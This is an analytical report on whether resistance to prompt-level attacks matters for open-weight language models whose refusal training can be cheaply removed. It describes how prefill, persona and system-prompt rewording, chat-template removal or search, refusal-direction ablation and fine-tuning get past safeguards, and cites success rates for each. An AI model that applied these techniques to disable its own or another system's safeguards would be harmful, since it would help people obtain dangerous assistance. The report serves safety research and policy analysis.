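# Does resistance to prompt changes matter when a model's safety training can be cheaply removed?

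## What a released model's safeguards are, and the ways around them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight models. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one needs a single processor with 80 gigabytes.

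Developers try to stop these models from helping with serious harm, such as making weapons or malicious software. Their main tool is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Typically the developer first trains the model on examples of good refusals, then scores the model's own answers and adjusts its weights to make the better ones more likely.

All this happens after the model has absorbed an enormous body of text. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) stress in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that the model has by then learned a good deal that bears on harmful tasks. Refusal training leaves that knowledge mostly intact, so a person who wants to undo the training only has to stop the model from refusing and doesn't have to teach it anything. Developers can add a different kind of safeguard by keeping dangerous material out of the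 training text. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, but in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found no clear drop in the model's biology scores as a result.

A company that serves a model from its own machines has further protections. It can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. Almost none of these protections survive a release of the weights, which leaves whatever refusal training put into them. A filter is a separate program that someone running the model at home can leave out, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling it trivial for anyone who holds the model. The developer also can't recall a released model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively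 and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

### Changing what the model reads

There are two broad ways around a model's safety training. A configuration-level change alters the model's input but not its weights. Weight-level removal makes a lasting change to the weights that suppresses refusal. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between attacks on the input and tampering with a model's weights or internal activity.

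The simplest way around a model's safeguards is to make the request unchanged, repeatedly if necessary. Models choose their words with some randomness, so a request that is refused nine times may get an answer on the tenth. A person can also reword the prompt by wrapping the request in a role-play, disguising it, or adding text that a search program has found to work. Once someone finds a wording that works, others can reuse it with no skill. But Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) note in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that such wordings are brittle, and that finding new ones for a new model version often takes a lot of computation or manual work.

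The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Developers often put rules of conduct there, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system instructions above the user's. But someone running the model at home writes both. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) observe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and that anyone with full access to the model can leave that prompt out.

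The model receives the system's text, the user's text and its own as one continuous run, divided by a set of markers called the chat template that show which is which. Refusal training uses text in this format, so a person who alters or drops the markers gives the model text unlike the conversations in which it learned to refuse. Doing so may also make the model less useful. OpenAI warns developers that gpt-oss needs its own format to perform at its best.

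Finally there is prefill, text placed at the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. To see why this works, it helps to look at how a model produces an answer. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request $x$ and the tokens already in the answer, it computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. Nothing in the formula records who wrote the earlier tokens. If somebody else supplies the first $k$ of them, written $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, the model starts at the next position and computes

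$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k).$$

Once the answer already reads as though the model had agreed, a refusal is an odd way to go on, and its probability falls.

### Why the first words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, though a model could in principle learn to break off and refuse at any point in an answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of a small Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. The version without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its answers for it with a few words of refusal, the most effective opening reduced that figure to 2.1%, making the model look almost as safe as the chat version.

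Qi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model token by token, on answers that were harmful from the start. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They offer a plausible reason, which is that people rarely write training examples that begin by helping and then refuse. When training scores the model's own answers instead, the model soon learns to open with a refusal, so it almost never gets to a point where a late refusal would earn a better score.

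The same shallowness helps explain why fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, undoes refusals so fast. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. The weaknesses to prefill and to fine-tuning may therefore share a cause. To counter prefill, Qi and colleagues trained on answers that start harmfully and then turn to refusal. For fine-tuning, they proposed limiting how far the predictions for the first tokens can shift, but that works only where the defender controls the fine-tuning, and a person with the weights has no reason to use it.

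Struppek and colleagues say that gpt-oss and one of the Qwen reasoning models have stronger internal safeguards than earlier generations had. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes that the model work through an explicit assessment and decision before it answers.

### Changing the weights

Refusal-direction ablation, often called abliteration, removes a model's internal signal that tracks refusal, without retraining. Arditi and colleagues looked for this signal in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a request. In 13 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, they compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and took the difference as a candidate for the signal. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including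 one about the health benefits of yoga. The method needs no examples of harmful answers.

A person can erase the signal each time the model runs, or edit the weights once so that the model never produces it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that the two approaches have mathematically identical effects but pose different threats. Researchers classify the method in different ways. Kuo and colleagues call it an inference-time attack, meaning one made while the model runs, even though they carry it out by editing the weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, place it among attacks on a model's internal representations. In this report, it counts as weight-level removal, because anyone can save and share the edited weights, and others can then use them without knowing anything about the method.

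Wallace and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing and fine-tuning that makes it better at subjects such as biology or hacking. Only anti-refusal training gets around the safeguard. Capability training makes the model itself more dangerous and requires far more from the attacker. The adversary they simulated had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Hossain and colleagues note that refusals can also weaken by accident when somebody fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose.

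Some developers use tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep safeguards in place when others alter the weights. One method simulates attacks during training so that the model's refusals survive them. Another makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Casper and colleagues expect no such method to hold against enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make removing the safeguards laborious.

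The remaining route is to use a modified copy, a model that someone else has republished after removing its refusal, which requires no work on the weights. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Struppek and colleagues used a public modified copy to write prefills that an ordinary model might have declined to write, and noted that using such a copy spares an attacker the trouble of making one.

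### Who can use which route

What a person can change depends on how they reach the model.

| Route | User of an app | Customer of a hosted service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | yes | yes | yes |
| Reworded prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| System prompt | no | usually | yes |
| Changed chat template | no | not as a rule | yes |
| Prefill | no | on some services | yes |
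| Refusal-direction ablation | no | no | yes |
| Fine-tuning | no | on some services | yes |
| Modified copy | only if the operator runs one | only if the operator runs one | yes |

Hosted services differ most over whether they allow prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to customers who wanted answers in a fixed format or without a preamble. Anthropic's API reference now warns that models without support for prefill return an error. These include Claude 4.6 and later models, according to the software maker Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Other companies still offer prefill. Moonshot AI's guide to the Kimi API explains how to make its K3.1 Pro model begin its answer with a given text. Alibaba Cloud allows the same for the open-weight Qwen models it hosts, except when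 they reason before answering. A provider can block prefill only on its own servers, so anyone running a downloaded model can still use it.

Someone who holds the weights can also combine ways around the safeguards, as Kuo and colleagues did when they added a prefill to an ablated model. An app user can become a holder by downloading the weights, if their hardware can run the model. Small models need only modest hardware, but DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 335 gigabytes even at four bits each, far more than a home computer's memory. People who want to run a model of that size generally have to rent machines or rely on somebody else's.

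### Cost, skill and reach

Routes around a model's safeguards can be compared by resources, skill and reach. Resources are the money, computing power and time that a route takes. Skill is what a person has to know, from how to type a sentence to how to run a training program. Reach is the number of people who could use the route, whether or not they do. A route with vast reach can have few users, perhaps because people haven't heard of it or because something easier is available.

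Removing safeguards from a model's weights takes the method, the hardware and some patience, but the maker only has to do it once. Everyone else can download the modified model and run it for about what the original would have cost them. Counting the maker's work for every user therefore overstates how hard a modified model is to obtain, though users still have to find the file, choose among versions of uneven quality and get it running.

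Researchers measure how well a way around the safeguards works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a response judged harmful. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how attempts were counted and how responses were judged. Struppek and colleagues counted a prefill strategy as successful on a request if any of five variants worked. Kuo and colleagues, testing ablation on an eight-billion-parameter model, allowed 96 configurations for each request and counted the best result. A program that judges responses only by looking for phrases of apology will score gibberish as a success.

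### The two views

On one view, resistance to prompts and prefills doesn't matter for an open-weight model, because someone who has the weights will remove its refusals. One capable person can do this and publish the result, which can't then be recalled and which others can use without that person's skill. Hardening the original against prefills protects only that file, while people can download another with much the same abilities and no refusals. Wallace and colleagues see "one key flaw" in the common practice of reporting how often a new model refuses, because it covers only the version the developer released. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss, trained it further towards harm and measured what it could then do, and OpenAI used the results in deciding to release it. On this view, safety has to come from what the model cannot do even when it complies, and from the choice of whether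 to publish it.

The opposing view is that resistance to prompt changes still matters because many people who might misuse a model use it through an app or a hosted service and never touch the weights, yet all of them can reword a request. Struppek and colleagues point out that a prefill takes minimal code, and several providers support it through their own interfaces, so a customer can use one without a graphics processor, training data or any knowledge of how a model works inside. Prefills also work on the day of release, before anyone has made a modified copy, and on models too large to run at home. Every extra step, even finding and installing a different file, deters some of the people who would have tried typing a sentence. Refusals that withstand such attempts therefore stop casual and impulsive users, even if an expert could use another method. If Qi and colleagues are right that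 prefill and fine-tuning exploit the same shallowness in safety training, work on resisting prefills may eventually make fine-tuning attacks harder too.

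## The cheapest-route argument and its conditions

The claim that prompt resistance is pointless assumes that would-be misusers behave in a simple way. Each is willing to put in a certain amount of effort. There are several routes around the safeguards, each requiring some effort, and the person takes the easiest. They succeed if that route takes no more effort than they are willing to put in, and give up otherwise.

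In symbols, let $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots$ be the costs of the routes, cheapest first, and let $N(c)$ be the number of people willing to spend at least $c$. At the start $N(c_1)$ people succeed. If the developer closes the cheapest route, everyone who used it looks at the next one, and $N(c_2)$ succeed. Closing the route therefore stops

$$N(c_1) - N(c_2)$$

people, the ones who would have paid $c_1$ and won't pay $c_2$. Perfect hardening isn't necessary for this. Once the hardened route costs more than $c_2$, nobody uses it anyway, and any further work on it achieves nothing.

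### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the argument works. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful answer from an open-weight model. Of these, 400 will spend at least ten minutes on it, 250 of those 400 will spend at least half an hour, and 20 of those 250 will spend a day. A configuration-level change takes ten minutes, obtaining a modified copy of the model takes thirty, and making one takes a day.

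At first, 400 people succeed by changing the model's configuration. Suppose the developer then trains the model so that no configuration-level change works. The 250 more patient people find a modified copy instead, and the other 150 give up. If nobody has published a copy, the next easiest route is to make one, and only 20 people succeed. But if a copy also takes ten minutes to find and install, all 400 switch to it and the training stops nobody.

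Counting people gives everyone equal weight, regardless of how much harm each would cause. Suppose instead that the 20 most persistent people cause 90% of the harm and the other 380 share the remaining 10% equally. The 150 who give up rather than spend half an hour are among those 380, so they account for 150/380 of that 10%, or about 4% of the total harm.

| Invented situation | Successes before hardening | Successes after | Harm prevented if spread evenly | Harm prevented if 20 people cause 90% |
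|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy takes thirty minutes | 400 | 250 | 37.5% | about 4% |
| No copies circulate | 400 | 20 | 95% | 10% |
| A copy takes ten minutes | 400 | 400 | 0% | 0% |

The same arithmetic applies to defences against weight-level removal. Suppose the developer leaves the prompt routes open and somehow gets every modified copy taken down. A configuration-level change still takes ten minutes, so 400 people still succeed. Hardening the configuration alone stops 150 people, removing the copies alone stops none, and doing both stops 380, so each defence stops more people when the other is in place. Anyone who dismisses prompt resistance on these grounds must also dismiss tamper-resistant training for a model whose safety training a prefill can bypass.

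### Weakest-link reasoning

Security engineers have long argued this way. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, quotes a textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration", under which defenders should expect an intruder to use any available means. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) formalizes a version of this principle. It models an attack as a path through a network, with a chance of success equal to the product of the chances at each step. The attacker takes the path most likely to succeed, so the defender spends money to lower the highest chance of success across all paths. The model assumes that an attacker who fails at any step is detected and thrown out. Someone running a language model at home doesn't face that risk and can try one route after another.

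Herley thinks the principle leads to absurd results when people apply it to everything. If a defender has to block every attack, then blocking all but one is worth no more than blocking none, and almost every individual security measure has no marginal benefit. Defence would also look hopeless, because nobody can list all possible attacks. Yet most internet users ignore most security advice and mostly come to no harm.

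Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a criminal who attacks millions of accounts can't study each owner, so he has to choose one method that makes a profit on average when applied to everybody. Suppose one person in a hundred uses their dog's name as a bank password, and a program can find the dog's name for one person in a hundred and the bank username for one in a hundred. The criminal then gets into one account per million people attacked, and every rival who tries the same trick gets into the same account. The careless owner is safe because too few others are careless in the same way. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence, because whether an attack is profitable depends on how careful the whole population is.

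Less of this applies to open-weight models than critics of weakest-link reasoning might hope. Florêncio and Herley distinguish mass attackers from those who target a particular person, and they accept that security against the second kind depends on the weakest link. A released model is much more like the particular person, because everyone who wants a harmful answer can work on the same file, and a method that works on it once will work for others. Their analysis also leaves out people who act from anger, curiosity or a wish for notoriety, and many misusers of a language model may have no financial motive. It is still useful to consider how much effort each route takes, since a route open to everybody in principle can be too much trouble for most people.

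A defender of the weakest-link view can also turn Herley's own categories against him. He calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, so that with $C(N)$ as the cost of attacking $N$ people,

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N).$$

In his earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley writes that scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people than attacks that need work on each target. He says everybody must defend against scalable attacks, and advises defenders to look for attacks they can neglect among the non-scalable ones. Modified copies of a model are scalable too, since the maker's work doesn't grow with the number of downloads.

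This reply is good, but a prompt wording or a prefill also scales once somebody posts it, so the comparison depends on how much work each route leaves for everyone else. Herley notes that even a small cost per target can spoil a scalable attack, as with proposals to charge senders for email. The extra twenty minutes in the worked example have the same effect on 150 people, but only if the shorter route is closed.

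Another objection to weakest-link reasoning is that good systems have layers. The essay *The Weakest Link Fallacy* gives the example of payment cards. Card readers hold a regularly updated list of card numbers involved in fraud, so a criminal can abuse a card repeatedly, but only for a short time. A hosted language model can have layers of this kind. Defenders of weakest-link reasoning can reply that a downloaded model doesn't, which seems right when someone runs the model at home.

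### Who has the weights, and who knows what to do with them

In the worked example, all 1,000 people had the weights. Suppose instead that half of them can only use the model through an app or a hosted service, and that they are as patient on average as the rest. Of the 400 who succeed at first, 200 are in this group and can no longer succeed after the hardening. Of the other 200, 125 are willing to spend half an hour on a modified copy. The total after the hardening is therefore 125 successes, compared with 250 when everyone could switch to a modified copy.

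Defenders of the weakest-link view can answer that hosted services should protect themselves with filters, account bans and a block on prefill, which work better than the model's own refusals. They can also say that an operator may offer a modified copy as a service, which would give the locked-out group a route again. The point about filters is fair for careful providers, but a small company that puts an open-weight model behind a website may install no filter, leaving refusal training as the only safeguard. Whether hardening is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how many people use such services.

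The example also assumed that people know every route. If 100 of the 250 patient people have never heard of modified copies, only 150 succeed after the hardening. But people who keep getting refusals will search for a way round them, and a single forum answer is enough to tell them about the copies. Hardening the original might even send more people looking for copies.

That is probably true of persistent people and less so of impulsive ones. It is more accurate to add the effort of finding out about a modified copy to the effort of getting it running, and to expect the first to fall as word spreads. The benefit of hardening therefore changes over time. On the day of release no modified copy exists, and in the example hardening stops 380 people. Once somebody publishes a copy that takes thirty minutes to get running, hardening stops 150. If better software later cuts this to ten minutes,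 hardening stops nobody. The total benefit therefore depends heavily on how long each stage lasts.

### Whether the copy is as good, and compared with what

So far we have assumed that a modified copy is a perfect substitute for the original. But if removing the refusals also damages the model, some people who obtain a copy won't get what they wanted. If a modified copy gives usable help to four out of five of them, for example, 200 people succeed after the hardening instead of 250.

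The weakest-link argument may still hold even if removing safety training damages the model, for two reasons. First, a misuser only needs a model that is good enough for the task, which may be well short of the original's full ability, and a damaged copy of a strong model may still outperform an intact weak one. Second, configuration-level changes, such as dropping the chat template, can also make answers worse. The right comparison is therefore between a copy with altered weights and the original under an unusual prompt. Either could perform better, and experiments are needed to measure how much damage each change does.

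Misusers can also turn to a different model or a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds its analysis around this point. It defines the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk they bring compared with closed models or existing technology. For example, an open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.

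Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers assessing marginal risk to name the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and then give evidence that open models add to that risk. Researchers should also consider how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They stress that the gaps leave those studies insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, but don't make them wrong.

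"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk in two cases. It rates the risk as low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The paper finds a considerable marginal risk for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, non-experts find it much easier to use than photo-editing software.

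The cheapest-route argument is a claim about marginal risk. Its baseline is a world already full of modified copies, and it concerns how much risk a model that gives way to prefills adds to that world. In the example, the model adds no risk if a copy takes ten minutes to get. If the baseline is instead the day of release, the model allows 380 more people to succeed. Much of the disagreement over prompt resistance may come from people choosing different baselines without saying so.

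The argument can also be pushed too far. If a search engine supplies the same information in ten minutes, closing every route around the model's safeguards stops nobody. Anyone who thinks prompt resistance is useless because modified copies exist must therefore explain why the model's refusals, or the decision to release it, matter at all. The usual answer is that a capable model offers help that a search engine doesn't. This holds for some tasks, and for those the main question is whether modified copies are available.

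The image case gives the weakest-link view some support. Kapoor and colleagues say that even if future models have robust safeguards, people will keep misusing the ones already released. They also think it is feasible and right to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to make such images, but infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying general models. A crackdown makes the tailored models harder to obtain, but by the arithmetic of the worked example, that helps only if the unmodified model isn't an equally easy way to get the same image.

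### How harm is spread

In the worked example, 150 people gave up under both assumptions, but the harm prevented was 37.5% under one and about 4% under the other. Neither figure holds for every kind of misuse. Someone who makes a single sexualised picture of a classmate has already harmed somebody, so the impulsive majority may cause a large share of the total harm from that kind of misuse. With weapons capable of mass killing, nearly all the expected harm comes from a few people who would work at it for a long time. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers discussing cybersecurity often lump different threats together, and the same mistake is easy to make here.

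*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could estimate the risk from the persistent few by measuring the effort needed to defeat its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical company pays a red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The company records how long the team spends and how many requests it gets through, and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be with no safeguards.

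The company then asks experts how long a novice would persist and how likely the novice is to succeed after a given time. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and only somebody who spends more than two weeks on the project counts as making an attempt. The yearly risk in a situation $A$ is

$$R(A) = aD \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ the expected damage from a success, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time people invest, and $p_A(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The company works this out for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without any model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

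Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. Suppose a novice would make $Q$ harmful requests per day if nothing got in the way, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra time $E(r)$, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where "pre" means without safeguards and "post" means with them. The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, only later, and some novices will have given up by then.

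The structure is close to that of the cheapest-route argument, with a gradual chance of success in place of pass or fail. A person who installs a modified copy spends half an hour once, and after that the model doesn't refuse, so $E(r)$ is half an hour however many requests they make. That is negligible compared with two weeks of work, so the risk is almost the same as with no safeguards. If a person instead has to reinvent a prompt wording for every request, $E(r)$ grows with $r$ and could reach weeks. But a developer who keeps that effort high only slows people who have no modified copy to use. The weakest-link view is therefore well supported for patient and dangerous novices once a capable copy circulates.

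Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. This is a mechanical way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the company's limit, because misuse attempts take time. The company allows itself one month to fix the problem or restrict access. A published modified copy has much the same effect as a universal jailbreak, but the three months don't help a developer who can neither patch the model nor withdraw it.

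For this reason the safety case doesn't extend to open-weight models, and Clymer and colleagues confine it to models a company serves itself. One of its claims is that the safeguards will stay in place, and their evidence is that no outsider seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. That stops being true when the weights are public. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a safety case based on what a model can't do from one based on measures that control its use. For a model with public weights, the developer has to rely mainly on the first kind, in line with the weakest-link view.

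We can infer little from this about someone who gives up after ten minutes, because Clymer and colleagues wouldn't count that as an attempt. They say their kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It would be a mistake to apply its result for two-week projects to impulsive misuse.

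### Deterrents other than effort

People also give up for reasons that have little to do with how long an attack takes. Herley points out that a criminal who steals a bank password still has to get the money out, and that banks can reverse most transfers. Getting a harmful answer from a language model is often a similarly early step. If the hard part is buying materials or finding victims, both routes around the safeguards may matter less than they seem.

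Fear of being caught is another deterrent. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary company that checks its customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. They convert bans into lost time to include them in the calculation. The weakest-link reply is that these measures push careful people towards a downloaded copy, which no provider can monitor. This makes the copy more attractive to somebody planning a crime than its thirty minutes suggest, and stronger prompt resistance in the original wouldn't change that.

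Impulsive people may behave differently, because typing a forbidden question can feel like a joke or a dare, whereas looking for a model advertised as having no refusals requires them to admit what they are after. Some people who would spend thirty minutes rewording a prompt might not spend five looking for such a model. The weakest-link reply is that many people download these models for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction or avoiding needless refusals, so having one carries little stigma and using it may already be a habit. Both accounts are plausible, and neither Herley nor Clymer and colleagues measure how often the extra step deters people.

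Finally, the number of people who try may depend on how easy the routes are. The worked example fixed it at 1,000, and the simulation by Clymer and colleagues also assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts. If a ten-minute trick becomes widely known, it may attract people who wouldn't have looked for one. Hardening would then also reduce the number of attempts, a benefit that the formula $N(c_1) - N(c_2)$ leaves out. But a modified copy that anyone can install in ten minutes would attract those people just as well.

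## Tests of plain requests, prompts, templates and prefilled answers

In the worked example, the quickest way around a model's safeguards took ten minutes. But if a model answers a harmful question as soon as somebody types it, that person has the answer in a few seconds and needs no workaround. The value of resisting prompt changes and prefilled answers therefore depends on how often the model refuses harmful requests that are asked plainly.

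### How often models refuse a plain request

In a 2026 pilot benchmark, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each test was a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers stated a wish to cause harm in some prompts, posed as a researcher in others, and gave no reason in the rest.

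The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful aim, and 42% of the time when the user claimed the same request was for research, a claim that takes no skill and about one sentence to make up.

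Two of the 27 models were modified copies that complied with nearly everything, raising the average compliance rates. Assuming every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused outright about 61% of the time. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and refusals varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

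Other test sets give very different results. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a well-known 2023 set in which most prompts state their harmful aim bluntly. Plain requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on 11 of the models and 11.7% of the time on the other. Developers have had years to train against requests like these, and a model can do well on AdvBench and still answer many harmful questions on subjects its developer didn't think of.

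Hacking may be one of the subjects where plain requests work. In July 2026 two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators asked it to build working attacks for 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and to break into a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

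Kimi K3 had limited success at these tasks. It reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 browser tasks. It still did better than the strongest open-weight model of the month before. UK AISI and CAISI first published their results a few days before the weights were due out, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

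The assessment is weak evidence about refusal in general. The two institutes describe their tests as preliminary and selective, and give no refusal rate. Security staff also routinely write attacks for known flaws, so Moonshot may have decided that the model shouldn't refuse such requests.

If a model already answers a plain request, training it to resist prefilled answers won't stop anyone from getting that information, and neither will tamper-resistant training or a campaign against modified copies. How much these defences help therefore varies by subject, even within the same model. If a model refuses most requests about explosives, that refusal is worth protecting, but if it also answers most questions about avoiding detection, its developer would do better to train it to refuse those before trying to protect the refusal.

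### Personas and system prompts

People often reword a request after a model refuses it. How well this works depends heavily on the model. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes an attempt to generate hateful text to train software that detects it. The researchers sent 3,400 direct requests to each of three hosted models, and another 3,400 that told the model to write as a particular character. With the character instruction, refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed any that were worded unusually. None of the three models is open-weight or recent, but the method requires only typing and works through an app.

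Someone who holds the weights can also rewrite the system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured how much difference this makes when the instructions are ordinary ones a business might write. They tested 13 models, most open-weight, under eight families of system prompt, including one with instructions to answer directly when that was safe and another with instructions to refuse requests that might enable harm.

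A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply have become readier to refuse everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

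$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily.

System prompts mainly changed $c$, which averaged 0.553 under instructions to answer directly and 0.302 under instructions to refuse. All 13 models moved in the same direction. The significant differences in $d'$ between prompt families were small, at most from 2.25 to 2.46. If $d'$ is 2.4 in both cases, a model with these average values of $c$ refuses about 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones when instructed to answer directly, and about 82% and 7% when instructed to refuse.

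So an ordinary system prompt changes the refusal rate for unsafe requests by about eight percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. The averages are also based partly on small samples, since Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three closed models on 30 requests or fewer.

A developer can use the same effect to make a model safer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested a safety-minded system prompt combined with safety instructions in the chat template. Refusals of malicious prompts rose by 12.5% on average, and the models refused none of the harmless requests. A company that hosts an open-weight model could get this benefit almost for free, but someone running the model at home can delete the instructions.

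Hostile system prompts get more harmful answers. As part of a larger experiment, Shen and colleagues used an automated search to rewrite only the system message of a small, old Llama 2 model that had refused every plain request. The best single version got harmful answers to 28.8% of the 520 requests. At least one of the best five versions got a harmful answer to 51.9% of them, and the model refused the rest under all five.

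### Changed chat templates

The system message is only one part of the chat template, and changing the markers around it can have a larger effect. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed all the markers from the input to four small open-weight models. The share of answers judged harmful rose from zero to 50% for Llama 3, from zero to 12.7% for Llama 2, from 22.9% to 55.6% for Mistral and from 3.7% to 40.4% for Vicuna. Replacing the markers with another model's had much less effect, succeeding on no more than 9% of requests for three of the four models. For Mistral, this was a lower success rate than plain requests achieved.

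Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Shen and colleagues repeated the template removal on six small models, some of them newer. It worked on 73.1% of requests for one DeepSeek model, but on 21.5% for Gemma 3, 12.5% for Qwen3 and 5.8% for Qwen2.5. It also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by as much as 30%, and the models often produced meaningless repetition. Dropping the template is easy for a person without special knowledge, but it is unreliable and may make the answer worse.

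Shen and colleagues then showed that a careful change can avoid this damage. Their program repeatedly altered small parts of the template and favoured versions that drew out harmful answers while leaving general knowledge intact. On 12 models of up to 70 billion parameters, the best single template for each model succeeded on 90.5% of requests on average, and the best five together succeeded on 98.2%. Accuracy fell by only 1.1% on average.

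Finding such a template takes far more computing than a casual user would do. The program ran 100 rounds of 520 requests for each model, or 52,000 answers, on a server with four data-centre processors. A second language model suggested the changes to the template. But the finished template is short and works on most requests without further adjustment, so other people can copy it, though they still need to know where the text goes.

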